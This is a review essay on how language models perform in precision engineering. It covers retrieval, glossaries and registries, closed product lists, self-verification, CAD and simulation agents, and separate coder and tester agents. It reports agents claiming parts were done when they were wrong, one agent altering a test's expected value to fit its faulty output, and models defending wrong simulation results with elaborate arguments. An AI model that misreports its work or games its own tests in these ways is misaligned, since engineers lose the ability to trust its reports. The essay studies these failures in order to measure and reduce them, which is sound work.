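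Better software could catch some of these mistakes. EngTrace's arithmetic check skips the symbols and recomputes only the numbers. A program that evaluated the formula as written, with P = 7.5 and A = 6.48, would get 1.157 and report a mismatch. Bekele's method cards avoid the problem because the program runs the same formula that appears on the card.

A derivation can also take the right number from the wrong place. The bearing and the spacer both have a tolerance of ± 0.005 mm, so a trace that used the bearing's tolerance twice would still give 0.020 mm. The error would show only when somebody revised one of the two drawings. Puduppully and colleagues built a checker for this kind of fault. It compares the quantities each step uses with those it should use. On their hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers from the model trained on clean solutions had invalid traces, and over half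 of those traces passed every check on form and arithmetic. The right quantities are available to their checker because a program generated the problems. A reviewer of a real design would need each value in the trace to be labelled with its part and drawing.

Arguments are harder to check than calculations. *VeryTrace* (2026) translates a model's reasoning into a formal structure, re-executes the calculations and checks the remaining steps by other means. On a set of school mathematics problems, it accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. According to the paper, deductive steps are often difficult to validate by symbolic execution alone. A precision design depends on many such steps, for example "This bearing needs the worst-case method because the cover would squeeze it."

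The reply is right that a reviewer can judge a derivation without knowing how the model produced it, but the reviewer must do more than recompute the numbers. The NRC accepts an alternative calculation as a design check. For the channel, one would confirm 0.864 m but leave the inverted formula in the file. Someone must also compare the formula with the standard, which takes a minute if the trace cites the right clause and much longer if it cites nothing.

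## How far supplied data and source checks reduce invention

A model can't reliably cite the right clause from memory, so engineers supply the clause, or the data, along with the question. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this prevents a lot of invented content. It does less to prevent missed exceptions and rules applied to the wrong case. Some of the most impressive results come from tests that did not measure whether the answers were correct.

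### Finding the right passage

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) puts passages from chosen documents into the context window before the model answers. Software splits the documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an engineer asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Many systems also search for exact words, which helps with identifiers such as drawing numbers.

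For the bearing housing, retrieval could return a superseded drawing instead of the current one if both match the question equally well. It could also find a rule but miss an exception in a later section. Even with the right table from ISO 286, the model could read the wrong row and give a wrong value with a genuine citation.

Splitting a document into chunks for retrieval can make a model's answers worse. *MCERF* (Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test with 1,449 questions about the 140-page rulebook of Formula SAE, a student racing-car competition. Models that received only the 12 or 15 chunks most similar to the question did significantly worse than the same models with the whole rulebook, although supplying the whole rulebook could cost 25 times as much. The MCERF system retrieves images of complete pages, which keeps tables and figures intact. Its average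 accuracy was 32.6% higher, in relative terms, than the best earlier retrieval result, but it also used a newer model, which may explain part of the gain.

In *GEMS-RAG*, Azad, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that preserves more of a standard's structure. It records each paragraph's section, the figures and sections the paragraph refers to, and whether the paragraph is mandatory, advisory, optional or explanatory. They tested 12 models on 150 questions about the US manual for road signs and signals. The best, Claude Fable 5, earned full credit on 80% of them.

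Claude Fable 5 earned full credit on 29 of the 30 questions that had no answer in the manual, which is encouraging because some models often guess when they lack a fact. On the 120 questions the manual does answer, it earned full credit on 91, or 76%. It lost points mostly for omitting definitions, exceptions, quantities, thresholds or citations. On questions about text alone, its answers scored 99.3% for keeping to the evidence and 89.5% for completeness.

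These scores depend partly on another model, GPT-5.6, which graded the answers against a fixed key. People checked only the verdicts in which it had little confidence. Azad and colleagues report that the system found sufficient evidence for 93.3% of questions, but they counted a single relevant passage as sufficient, even if the question needed both a rule and its exception.

### Answers that engineers graded

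In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks*, Russo, Bombini and colleagues (2026) built a retrieval system for three European train-control specifications, one of them 701 pages long. Ten engineers who knew the specifications wrote test questions and answers. Five typical users then asked the system these and other questions and graded its replies from 1 to 4, checking the specifications when in doubt.

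In the first round, 44% of the replies got the lowest grade and 23% the highest. The team then changed the software that finds the passages and rewrote the model's instructions. In the second round, 30% got the lowest grade and 39% the highest. The paper reports that the average grade rose from 1.25 to 2.69, but the first figure must be a mistake. The average calculated from the published percentages is 2.22, so the real gain was about half a point.

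The company wanted to run the system on its own computers, so it used a small model available in early 2024. A current model would probably do much better, so the grades are weak evidence about what retrieval can achieve today. They show that a system can have the right specification and still give many bad answers. The users also noticed more hallucinations when they asked what an acronym meant and the search returned poor passages.

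### Glossaries and registries

A glossary addresses the problem of ambiguous acronyms. The engineer lists the terms and their meanings, and the software puts the list in the model's standing instructions before each question. In precision design, for example, MMC can mean maximum material condition, a term from geometric tolerancing, or metal matrix composite. A glossary can specify which meaning applies to a drawing, but it can't supply the tolerance of a particular part.

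A data registry stores the facts about each item in fixed fields, and a program inserts the relevant records before the model answers. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a cooling-water valve whose raw record contains only an identifier and the number 100. The registry adds the unit (percent), the normal range (20–80%), the fault condition (above 95% for more than five minutes) and the pump the valve depends on. A record for the housing could hold its depth, tolerance, units, drawing number and revision.

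Because the program looks up an exact identifier, it can't return a passage that merely resembles the question. It can still return an old revision if nobody has updated the registry, and the model can still use the record for the wrong part. Registries also take work to prepare. Someone had to reconcile Trane's data first because it came from systems with different column names and units. Nine records added about 800 tokens to the prompt, but a building with over 200 sensors could need 15,000 to 20,000.

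A company could have a language model build the registry from its documents, but any mistakes in the registry would affect every later answer. Marandi, Hu and Modarres (2026) similarly warn in *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* that a missing element or wrong link in a structured model of machinery can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

### The Trane Technologies study

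Freeman and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to compare five methods, including a registry and a glossary. They ran each method 100 times on a single task, and each time they also generated an answer without it. GPT-5 then rated the answer produced with the method as better than the other, about the same or worse. The researchers revised four of the methods and tested all five again in ten runs.

| Method | Task | Better | Same | Worse | Better in the ten later runs |
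|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data registry | Explain why a cooling system blows warm air | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 (method unchanged) |
| Four specialised agents | Analyse a business-software failure | 80% | 19% | 1% | 10 |
| Glossary | Diagnose an air-handling fault | 77% | 22% | 1% | 6 |
| Repeat until answers agree | Plan a sensor-data project | 75% | 18% | 7% | 10 |
| Extract facts, then write | Plan the same project | 34% | 25% | 41% | 8 |

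The four agents worked in sequence. The first identified the cause of the failure, the second ranked the affected components, the third planned the repair and the fourth wrote the report. The revised version added a fifth agent to look for contradictions between them. The revised glossary included only the terms that appeared in the question.

In the repetition method, GPT-5 kept answering until it rated two consecutive answers at least 0.85 out of 1 for similarity, or until it had answered five times. Two similar answers can share an omission, so the revised method instead required the model to name exactly three flaws in its draft and correct them.

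The extraction method had the model list the facts and requirements in the request, then write an answer from the list. The resulting plans often omitted items such as monitoring, documentation and security. Freeman and colleagues say this happened because the writing step did not include the original request, and they fixed it by supplying the request as a checklist. But the first version's prompt, printed in their appendix, already contains the request, so their explanation is doubtful.

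Ten runs are too few to confirm most of the improvements. A method that still had an 80% chance of a "better" verdict would get that verdict in all ten runs about 11% of the time, so the fifth agent may have added nothing. The gain for extraction is harder to attribute to luck, since a method with a 34% chance would get eight or more "better" verdicts in ten runs only about 0.4% of the time.

### Why "better" doesn't mean correct

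The percentages measure how often a judge preferred one answer to another, not how often the answers were correct, so a method could win all 100 comparisons and be wrong every time. Suppose a drawing specifies a housing tolerance of ±0.010 mm. An ordinary prompt produces ±0.030 mm with no explanation, and a prompt with a glossary produces the same figure with a clear explanation. A judge could reasonably prefer the second answer, although both are wrong.

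GPT-5 both wrote the answers and judged them. If it gets a fact about compressors wrong in an answer, it may accept the same error when judging. Models used as judges may also favour long, well-organised answers and their own style. The judge's prompt contained the task and the two answers but no correct solution. Freeman and colleagues randomised the order of the answers, but the prompt labelled them "Control" and "Method", which revealed which one was supposed to be an improvement.

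A reference solution helps, but it doesn't make a model a dependable judge. In the EngTrace test of misstated rules, the model judges missed most of the errors even though they had the correct solution.

GPT-5 scored perfectly with the registry, but the registry already contained a large part of the answer. The question was why the system blew warm air and how the state of the compressor related to the valve, and the registry stated that a valve jammed closed causes the compressor to overheat. The score is good evidence that GPT-5 will use an explanation it receives, which is what an engineer wants when supplying a tolerance, but it does little to show that a registry improves diagnosis when nobody has written down the cause. All 100 runs also used the same fault, so they don't show how well the method works on other faults.

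A human reviewer read 20 of the registry comparisons and agreed that the answers had become more useful, but found the judge more tolerant of wordiness than an engineer would be. Nobody reported a similar check of the other four methods. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe their results as directional signals.

### Closed lists

A closed list gives the model every item it may choose, such as the approved materials or the bearings in stock. In *Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation*, Menxhiqi and Marinova (2026) tested this on a website that recommends engineering software from a database of 82 products. They measured what share of the product names in the answers were missing from the database.

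They combined the list with two other safeguards: database records for the relevant products, and a fixed output format with mandatory fields for each product's name and identifier. The figures below are averages for three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 144 answers per model in each row.

| Safeguards | Names not in the database, January 2026 models | February 2026 models |
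|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| Records | 22.1% | 19.1% |
| Closed list | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| Fixed format | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| Records and closed list | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| All three | 6.8% | 7.5% |

With the newer models, the list alone worked almost as well as all three safeguards together. Supplying the records instead left more than twice as many off-list mentions. The records also contained the product names, but they came without an instruction to use only those names. The study never removed just the list or just the records from the full set, so it doesn't show how much each contributes to the combined result. Having the models reason before answering did not consistently improve results.

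The fixed format increased invention on its own. Menxhiqi and Marinova suggest that a mandatory field leads the model to enter something even when it has no suitable product, but they didn't test a format that allowed blanks. Part of the increase may come from the counting, because their software finds nearly every name in a formatted answer but misses some in ordinary text. Their explanation about mandatory fields is still plausible enough that a form with a tolerance field should also accept "not found".

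The researchers classified the 197 most frequent off-list names and found no made-up products among them. About 59% of the mentions were real products that the database lacked, 23% were names that nearly matched listed products, and 18% were vague labels such as "Practical Tips". They did not classify the rarer names, which made up nearly a quarter of all off-list mentions, and a made-up name could easily be rare. Still, the study mainly measures whether models keep to a list. That matters to engineers too, because they may be unable to use a real bearing that their company hasn't approved.

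With all three safeguards, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named 19 products per answer, and 13.3% of its mentions were not on the list. The formula pⁿ predicts that about 93% of its answers would contain at least one such name, and 91.7% did. A program could reject every such name by checking it against the database.

Checking a choice against a list of permitted items does not show that it suits the job. A company might approve aluminium 6061 in both the T4 and T6 conditions. If the design calls for T6 strength and the model selects T4, the choice passes the check, but the part may yield.

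### Questions about the draft

Another method, chain-of-verification (CoVe), has the model check its own draft. The model lists the draft's factual claims, turns each into a question, answers the questions separately and corrects the draft where the answers disagree. For example, the claim that a housing's depth has a tolerance of ±0.030 mm becomes "What is the tolerance on the housing's depth?" This can catch an error that the model wouldn't repeat. But the model answers from its own knowledge, so if its training makes the wrong figure likely, it will probably give that figure again.

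*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Ashly Joseph of Cisco Systems, presents CoVe-RAG+, which answers the questions from retrieved documents instead. It gives each answer a confidence score, retrieves more documents if the score is low, and flags any claim it still can't confirm. It can catch a draft that misquotes its source, but it is likely to miss an error that comes from a superseded drawing, because the draft and the check can both rely on that drawing.

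The test used engineering questions drawn from two public datasets, along with 50,000 CAD files, 15,000 research papers and 30,000 sets of materials data. The models were fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2, both now old. The scores were:

| System | Precision | Recall | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe alone | 0.36 | 0.38 | 55.9 |
| Retrieval alone | 0.40 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| CoVe-RAG+ | 0.48 | 0.50 | 71.4 |

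FActScore estimates the percentage of individual statements in an answer that a reference source supports. Even with CoVe-RAG+, more than a quarter of statements lacked support. The paper's abstract reports a 28% improvement over both baselines, but that matches only the FActScore gain over CoVe alone. The gain over retrieval alone was 17%, which is the better measure of what the verification questions add.

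Five mechanical engineers, each with over ten years' experience, also rated a sample of 100 answers. On average, they gave CoVe alone 3.8 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 3.5 for compliance with standards, and gave CoVe-RAG+ 4.6 and 4.4. They didn't rate retrieval alone, so much of the difference may come from the retrieved documents rather than the verification questions. Joseph attributes 12% of the remaining errors to ambiguous questions, 8% to outdated standards and 6% to misread CAD data, which leaves about three-quarters unexplained.

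### When a citation makes an answer checkable

A citation can be useful without making the answer more accurate. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a system in which a program checks beams, trusses and frames against Chinese building codes. When a design fails one of the detailing checks, the system retrieves the relevant clause and adds it to the report. In a test on nine cases, removing this step left every final design compliant and barely changed the average quality score, from 72.4 to 72.3. The program had already found the violations, and the clause was there so that the engineer could look up the rule.

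A citation helps an engineer check a number only if it leads to that number in the source. "ISO 286" alone is not enough because the standard contains hundreds of tolerances, so the engineer also needs the edition, the table and the size range. Russo and colleagues display the retrieved passages beside each answer, which makes the comparison much quicker.

Software can do part of the checking. Azad and colleagues' system looks up every cited section, figure and table and rejects any that don't exist. This catches an invented section number, but a real section that has nothing to do with the claim would pass. A stricter program could require an exact quotation, confirm that it appears in the cited document, compare the number in the quotation with the one in the answer, and check the document's revision against the company's list of current drawings.

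A wrong answer could pass even these checks. The model might quote a general tolerance that a note elsewhere on the drawing overrides. Someone who understands the part has to read the quoted passage in context and decide whether it applies.

Without such checks, a good citation can make a reviewer less careful. A reviewer who opens the cited drawing and finds ± 0.010 mm will probably stop checking. If that drawing is revision B, and revision C widened the tolerance to ± 0.020 mm, the reviewer has approved a design that fails the worst-case calculation.

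## Whether a model can tell that its own design is wrong

An engineer could leave some checking to the model if it reliably flagged its own bad designs. Design agents usually finish by stating that the part or simulation is done, and some add a confidence figure. In tests from 2026, agents often reported incorrect work as done, including work that had passed tests they wrote themselves.

### Parts that render and simulations that converge

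CAD software will build any geometrically possible shape. If an 8 mm plate needs four holes all the way through it and the code makes them 5 mm deep, the software builds a valid plate with four blind holes. It reports no error because it has no record of the specification.

Similarly, when a simulation solver converges, it has found a solution to the equations in its input file, but those may not be the equations the engineer wanted. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this mismatch occurs, using MOOSE, an open-source program for simulating coupled effects such as heat, flow and deformation. Three language models wrote input files for 220 requests, and a program compared the equations, material values and boundary conditions in each file with those in an expert's version.

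Between 41% and 60% of the files that ran had at least one confirmed error, depending on the model, and the newer GPT-6 Sol had an error rate of 68%. In a subset that the researchers solved, 56 of 63 faulty files gave results more than 1% away from the expert's, compared with 6 of 48 files that passed every check. The OpenAI models ran with reasoning turned off, so their error rates may be lower in normal use.

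*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) sorts such errors by their effect and by how easily a user would notice them. Suppose a user asks for a simulation of moving atoms at 300 K with a time step of 2 femtoseconds. If the script uses a step of 1 femtosecond instead, the error is benign because the results stay valid. A temperature of 3000 K is a loud error because the results are obviously unphysical. A step of 3 femtoseconds is a silent error. The simulation finishes and the data look plausible, but the thermodynamics are wrong, and someone has to read the script to find the mistake.

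### Counting false reports of success

*Done Is Not Correct* defines a silent failure in CAD as an attempt that meets three conditions. The agent builds a valid solid, it reports that the part is done, and the part fails at least one check against the specification. The study uses two measures:

silent-failure rate = silent failures / all attempts

claim precision = correct parts reported as done / all parts reported as done

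For example, an agent might make 100 attempts at the bearing housing and report 80 as done. Of those 80, 60 are correct, 12 have code that crashes, and 8 produce valid solids with a wrong dimension. The silent-failure rate is 8/100 = 8%, and the claim precision is 60/80 = 75%. The 12 crashes lower the precision, but they are less dangerous than the 8 wrong solids because they produce nothing that could be machined. An agent could get a silent-failure rate of zero by never reporting anything as done, so the rate means little without the number of claims.

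The researchers wrote 13 specifications for single parts, including a washer, a stepped shaft, a counterbored plate and a flange with a ring of bolt holes. Two of the 13 required changes to an existing part. The CAD program measured each result exactly, and 122 checks compared the measurements with the specifications. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each tried every part three times, for a total of 156 attempts per way of working.

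| Way of working | Correct parts | Claim precision | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no measurements | 100 (64.1%) | 98 of 153 (64.1%) | 22 (14.1%) |
| Measurements on offer, claim allowed at any time | 100 (64.1%) | 67.6% | 14 (9.0%) |
| Measurements required before a claim | 121 (77.6%) | 121 of 126 (96.0%) | 5 (3.2%) |
| Separate planner, coder and checker | 96 (61.5%) | 85 of 89 (95.5%) | 4 (2.6%) |

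The agents reported success in 153 of 156 single attempts, so their reports did almost nothing to distinguish correct designs from wrong ones. Of the 55 false reports of success, 33 were about code that produced no valid solid and 22 were silent failures.

When stronger models reported a valid part as done, the part was less likely to be wrong. In single attempts, 37% of these parts were wrong for DeepSeek V3.2, 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8% for Qwen3.7-Max. The researchers had predicted that better models would improve much less on silent failures than on producing valid geometry, but they report that the results did not support this.

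### A rule about when to report success

The second and third rows of the table differ in one rule. In both, the test software ran the agent's code and returned the measured geometry, without the targets or a verdict. Under the looser rule, an agent could send new code and "DONE" in the same message, which ended the attempt before the agent saw measurements from that code. Under the stricter rule, the software rejected a "DONE" sent with new code, returned the measurements, and prompted the agent to confirm or correct the part. Silent failures fell from 14 under the looser rule to 5 under the stricter one, and claim precision rose from 67.6% to 96.0%.

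The 14 and the 5 are out of 156 attempts, while precision is the share of claims that were correct. Under the stricter rule, 121 of 126 claims were correct. The 67.6% precision under the looser rule is consistent with 100 correct parts out of 148 claims. If those are the numbers, about 34 of the 48 false claims under the looser rule were about code that built no valid part, which an engineer would notice at once. The rise in precision therefore probably overstates the gain in safety.

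The drop in silent failures is less certain than the gain in precision. A difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the rule had no effect (p = 0.056), and for Qwen3.7-Max, silent failures rose from 0 to 2. The researchers also ran the looser rule for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-Max three months after the stricter one, and accessed Claude Sonnet through a different service.

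The measurements were available under both rules, but under the looser rule an agent could finish without seeing them, so the feedback agents received was not necessarily identical. Agents under the looser rule produced 100 correct parts, the same number as single attempts did, which suggests that many finished without seeing the measurements. Gull and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5.4 mini rarely used a Python interpreter when they offered it one. The stricter rule may work mainly by ensuring that the agent receives the measurements and gets another chance to correct the part.

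An agent can disregard measurements that show its design is wrong. DeepSeek V3.2 made a flanged bushing whose 20 mm bore was 15 mm long instead of the required 30 mm. The measurements included the 15 mm length, and the agent noted in its last message that the bore was half as long as required, but it still ended the message with "DONE" and a confidence of 0.60.

The models' stated confidence was a poor guide in single attempts, averaging 0.97 although only 64% of the parts were correct. It became more useful once agents had to see measurements. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the chance that a correct part had a higher confidence than an incorrect one rose from 72% to 98%. Qwen3.7-Max's confidence remained useless because it was 1.0 for both correct and incorrect parts.

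### Errors in the checker

The study's own checks had also missed errors. After an engineering review, the researchers added checks for hole depth, bolt patterns and off-centre features, then regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail, and none changed the other way. The new checks exposed 17 silent failures, more than a third of the 48 in that set. One error they caught was in the plate with 5 mm holes.

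A mechanical engineer on the team then judged 81 parts without seeing the program's verdicts and agreed with it on 67. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.64. Ten of the 14 disagreements concerned an L-bracket whose specification could mean a base either 40 mm or 48 mm deep. Without the bracket, kappa was 0.87.

The bracket accounted for 13 of the 31 silent failures in the study's main results. Without it, there were 16 silent failures in 144 single attempts, 2 in 144 under the stricter rule and none with the separate checker. Measuring first therefore still led to fewer silent failures, but the absolute rates depend a lot on which parts are tested.

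The tolerances limit what a precision engineer can conclude from the study, because the checks test whether the CAD model is the right part, not whether it would fit the part it mates with. When the researchers halved every tolerance, no verdict changed, because the silent failures were gross errors such as a missing counterbore. At a quarter of the original tolerances, silent failures rose to 33 in single attempts, 17 under the stricter rule and 14 with the checker. The study did not test fits as close as the housing's ± 0.010 mm.

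### Code that works every time

Finite element analysis calculates stress and deformation in a part by dividing it into small elements and solving for how they move together. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor et al., 2026) gave ten models 33 introductory programming tasks from this field. Gemini 3 Pro solved 30 of them at least once in five runs, but only 26 in all five. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 29 at least once, but only 16 in all five.

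The models also had to write tests for each program. A test counted only if it accepted a correct program and rejected deliberately faulty ones. The best model, GPT-5, met this standard in 73.8% of its tests. A model can write a correct program without being able to write a test that shows it is correct. On one task, calculating the load at which a frame buckles, nine of the ten models wrote correct code when given all the supporting functions, but none of them wrote a test that counted.

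*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) extended the benchmark with 17 harder tasks, such as plates that bend and metals that deform permanently, and tested 15 newer models five times on each task. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best coding result, with correct code in 87.1% of single attempts, but only 49.9% of its tests counted. GPT-6 Astra scored about 82% on both measures.

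Six models also worked as agents that could run and revise their code before submitting it. To measure consistency, the researchers estimated two probabilities from the number of successes, c, in five trials:

Pass@3 = 1 − C(5 − c, 3) / C(5, 3)

Pass^3 = C(c, 3) / C(5, 3)

C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three items from n. Pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and Pass^3 is the chance that all three do. If three of the five trials succeed, every set of three trials contains a success, so Pass@3 is 100%. But only one of the ten sets consists entirely of successes, so Pass^3 is 10%.

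The table gives Pass^3 for single attempts and for two kinds of agent. SimpleAgent can only run Python code and submit a program, while OpenHands can also edit files, use a command line and browse the web.

| Model | Single attempt | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.9% | 77.1% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.4% | 64.1% | 72.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.9% | 57.1% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14.1% | 53.5% | 27.1% |
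| GLM-5.2 | 42.9% | 41.2% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.8% | 38.2% | 37.6% |

Claude Opus 5 with SimpleAgent had a Pass@3 of 96.5%, nearly 20 points above its Pass^3. The high Pass@3 would suit an engineer who can recognise the correct program among three candidates, but one who runs the agent once and uses the result needs a high Pass^3.

Running and revising code helped some models a lot and others not at all. Kimi K3 became less consistent with OpenHands, partly because some runs used up their budget before submitting anything. Claude Fable 5.1, the strongest model, had a Pass^3 of 79.4% in single attempts without any testing, slightly higher than any agent in the table.

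### Why wrong programs passed the agents' tests

The agents submitted 249 programs that failed the benchmark's evaluation. In every case, the agent had done some kind of check first. Hamdi and colleagues identified six weaknesses in these checks, and one case could have several.

| Weakness | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests covered too few cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
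| Tests checked only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took a symmetric stiffness matrix and correct rigid motion as confirmation |
| Test and program shared an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used it in both |
| Agent changed the test or its interpretation to fit the result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Agent changed the program after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna revised a strain calculation and submitted it without running it |
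| Test was too loose | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was checking |

A test can easily miss a mistake in a tolerance-stack program. Suppose the program uses root-sum-square when it should use the worst-case method. For a single part with a tolerance of ± 0.010 mm, both methods give 0.010 mm, so a test on one part passes. A test on the housing, bearing and spacer together would expose the mistake, because the program would return about 0.012 mm instead of 0.020 mm. But that test would also pass if the agent had used root-sum-square to calculate the expected answer.

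The percentages are approximate. Three language models assigned the labels and agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest. The analysis also left out the successful programs, so it doesn't show whether the agents that succeeded tested their work better.

### Separating the coder from the tester

Hamdi and colleagues then gave coding and testing to different agents. The tester received the task description and a compiled version of the program, but not the source code or the coder's messages. It wrote its own tests, reran them on each new version and sent comments to the coder. Only the tester decided when to submit. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, Pass@3 was 97.6% and Pass^3 was 88.8%, the best results in the study. With the roles reversed, Pass^3 was 84.7%.

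In one example, Claude Fable 5.1's first program for a rubber-like material matched a known solution to within about 10⁻¹¹, but it failed when GPT-6 Astra tried other loads and meshes. In one test, GPT-6 Astra moved the whole boundary by the same amount. The interior should have moved by that amount too, but it didn't. Claude Fable 5.1 traced the fault to a wrong derivative, and the third version of the program passed all 27 of GPT-6 Astra's checks and the benchmark's evaluation.

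It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from separating the roles. The study didn't run Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra as single agents that could execute code, and execution alone raised Claude Opus 5's Pass^3 by 11 points. The testers also approved some wrong programs, 6 of 85 (7%) in the better pairing and 10 of 85 (12%) in the other.

In *Done Is Not Correct*, a separate checker prevented most silent failures but didn't increase the number of correct parts. The coder received the checker's comments instead of the raw measurements. Of the 60 failed attempts, 53 never produced a valid solid. The checker also withheld approval from 11 correct parts. All three roles used the same model, so the checker may have shared some of the coder's misunderstandings.

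### Wrong physics with a plausible explanation

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes a case in which questioning the model led to more elaborate arguments for a wrong result. A researcher with a background in electrical engineering but no training in fluid flow or heat transfer used GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) and Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate a furnace in MOOSE. Methane flows through a tube, heats from 300 K to 1273 K and deposits graphene, a layer of carbon one atom thick, on copper foil. When the researcher asked for the whole simulation at once, it never converged. Building it in six stages worked, but several serious errors remained in simulations that ran normally.

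One was a conservation error. The amount of methane that the gas carries depends on the gas's density ρ, its velocity u and the methane's share of the mass, Y. The equation should therefore contain ∇·(ρuY), where ∇· stands for the net flow out of a point. Both models used ∇·(uY), which leaves out the density. This makes no difference if the density is constant, but here the gas expands about 4.2 times as it heats, and in a tube of constant width it speeds up by the same factor. With no reaction and no diffusion, the two versions give:

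correct: ρuY stays constant, and so does ρu, so Y doesn't change

wrong: uY stays constant while u rises 4.2 times, so Y falls to about 24%

The wrong equation makes methane disappear where none is reacting. In the actual simulation, diffusion evened out most of the false loss and left a dip of less than 1% around the copper, just where a real reaction would use up methane. Effectively removing the flow term to suppress the dip made the error worse, and methane fell to about 27% of its inlet value across much of the furnace. Both results could be mistaken for the effect of a reaction. Switching off the reactions exposes the error, because the methane level should then be the same at both ends of the tube. With the correct equation, the difference was below 0.01%.

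At the final stage, 98.5% of the simulated copper was covered after half a second, which Chiang and He estimate was about 200 times too fast. An earlier version had left out the factor (1 − θ), where θ is the covered share of the surface, which slows the growth as bare copper runs out. Claude restored it, but the next version contained an inverted density formula. When the researcher questioned the result, Claude justified it with the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed at which the gas flow supplies it. Claude answered a second question with a more detailed version of the argument, and a third with a different argument for the same conclusion.

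General checks didn't help, because the simulation converged, the coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and the mass balance was almost perfect. A short calculation would have been enough to raise the alarm. Dividing the number of carbon sites by the deposition rate gives the approximate time needed to fill the surface. With the values that the paper lists for the GPT versions, this is

6.3 × 10⁻⁵ / 7.13 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 880 seconds

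so the simulation may have been wrong by even more than a factor of 200.

GPT also set the gas velocity at the inlet to 14.6 m/s instead of 3.45 m/s. Nobody noticed for 13 prompts because the check at that stage covered the shape of the flow but not its speed. The ratio of the two speeds is almost exactly 1273/300, so the model had probably calculated the speed of the hot gas and applied it to the cold inlet.

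This was one researcher's experience with one problem and models that are no longer current, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors happen. GPT made the same kind of error as Claude, giving physical explanations for results that came from faulty formulas. The Duke students caught most wrong solutions in basic physics, but a newcomer to a specialised field may be unable to judge an argument about Damköhler numbers.

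### More review or new evidence

Asking a model to review its work again takes little effort. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the same model writes, criticises and revises an answer without outside information. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) cites earlier work in which self-criticism improved some answers, but models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks.

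A review can also introduce errors. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) cites work that distinguishes correcting wrong answers from preserving right ones, and both affect the result. If 80 of 100 calculations are right, and a review fixes 6 of the 20 wrong ones but spoils 8 of the right ones, only 78 are right afterwards. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) reports the same problem in simulation files, where a model's correction can disrupt parts that already worked.

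More careful instructions didn't help much either. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues used software to search for better prompts. They found no gain from general advice such as thinking carefully, but adding knowledge of mechanics helped. Song and colleagues had models write the specification before the code, but many of the files that ran still contained the wrong physics.

The self-checks that worked gave the model a result it could not assume. In the CAD study this was a measurement of the finished part, and in the furnace case it was a simulation without reactions, whose correct answer the researcher already knew. *AutoMOOSE* (2026) builds such checks into a separate agent, the Skeptic, which tests each finished simulation against physical laws it must obey. Failing a test is strong evidence of an error, but passing is weaker evidence that the simulation is correct, since the faulty graphene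 simulation conserved mass almost perfectly.

Outside evidence can mislead a model if it is based on the model's own misunderstanding. Song and colleagues gave models one chance to repair a simulation file, either after checking it themselves or with a program's list of differences between the file and a specification. When the specification was the model's own reading of the request, the list helped some models and hurt others. The models it hurt had changed correct code to match a misreading. As the researchers corrected the specification step by step for three models, the list went from less useful than a self-check to more useful for all three.

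## What feedback from simulators and geometry checks adds

In some design systems, the model proposes a design, a simulator or geometry program tests it, and the model revises it based on the result. After ten rounds of this process, o3 passed almost 60% of a set of EngDesign tasks. Lens design is a precision field well suited to this process because a program can calculate in seconds where the light will land.

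### One turn of the loop

*LENSDESIGNER* (2026) describes an agent that designs lenses made of several glass elements with spherical surfaces. One of its test tasks is to design a lens with a focal length of 40.31 mm, a 30° field of view and an aperture of F/4.5, meaning the focal length is 4.5 times the width of the aperture. The lens should focus light from each point in the scene into a spot with a root-mean-square (RMS) radius below 0.048 mm.

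The agent starts from an existing lens, because optimisation from a poor starting point tends to get stuck. Its library holds 180,000 computer-generated designs, and a program ranks them by how far they are from the task:

d = 10 × (field-of-view error) + w × (F-number error) + 0.01 × (spot radius)

Both errors are relative. The weight w is 1 if the stored lens's aperture is too small and 0.5 if it is too large, because closing an aperture is easier than opening it. Field of view counts most because it is very hard to widen later. A language model then picks five candidates from the twenty closest lenses.

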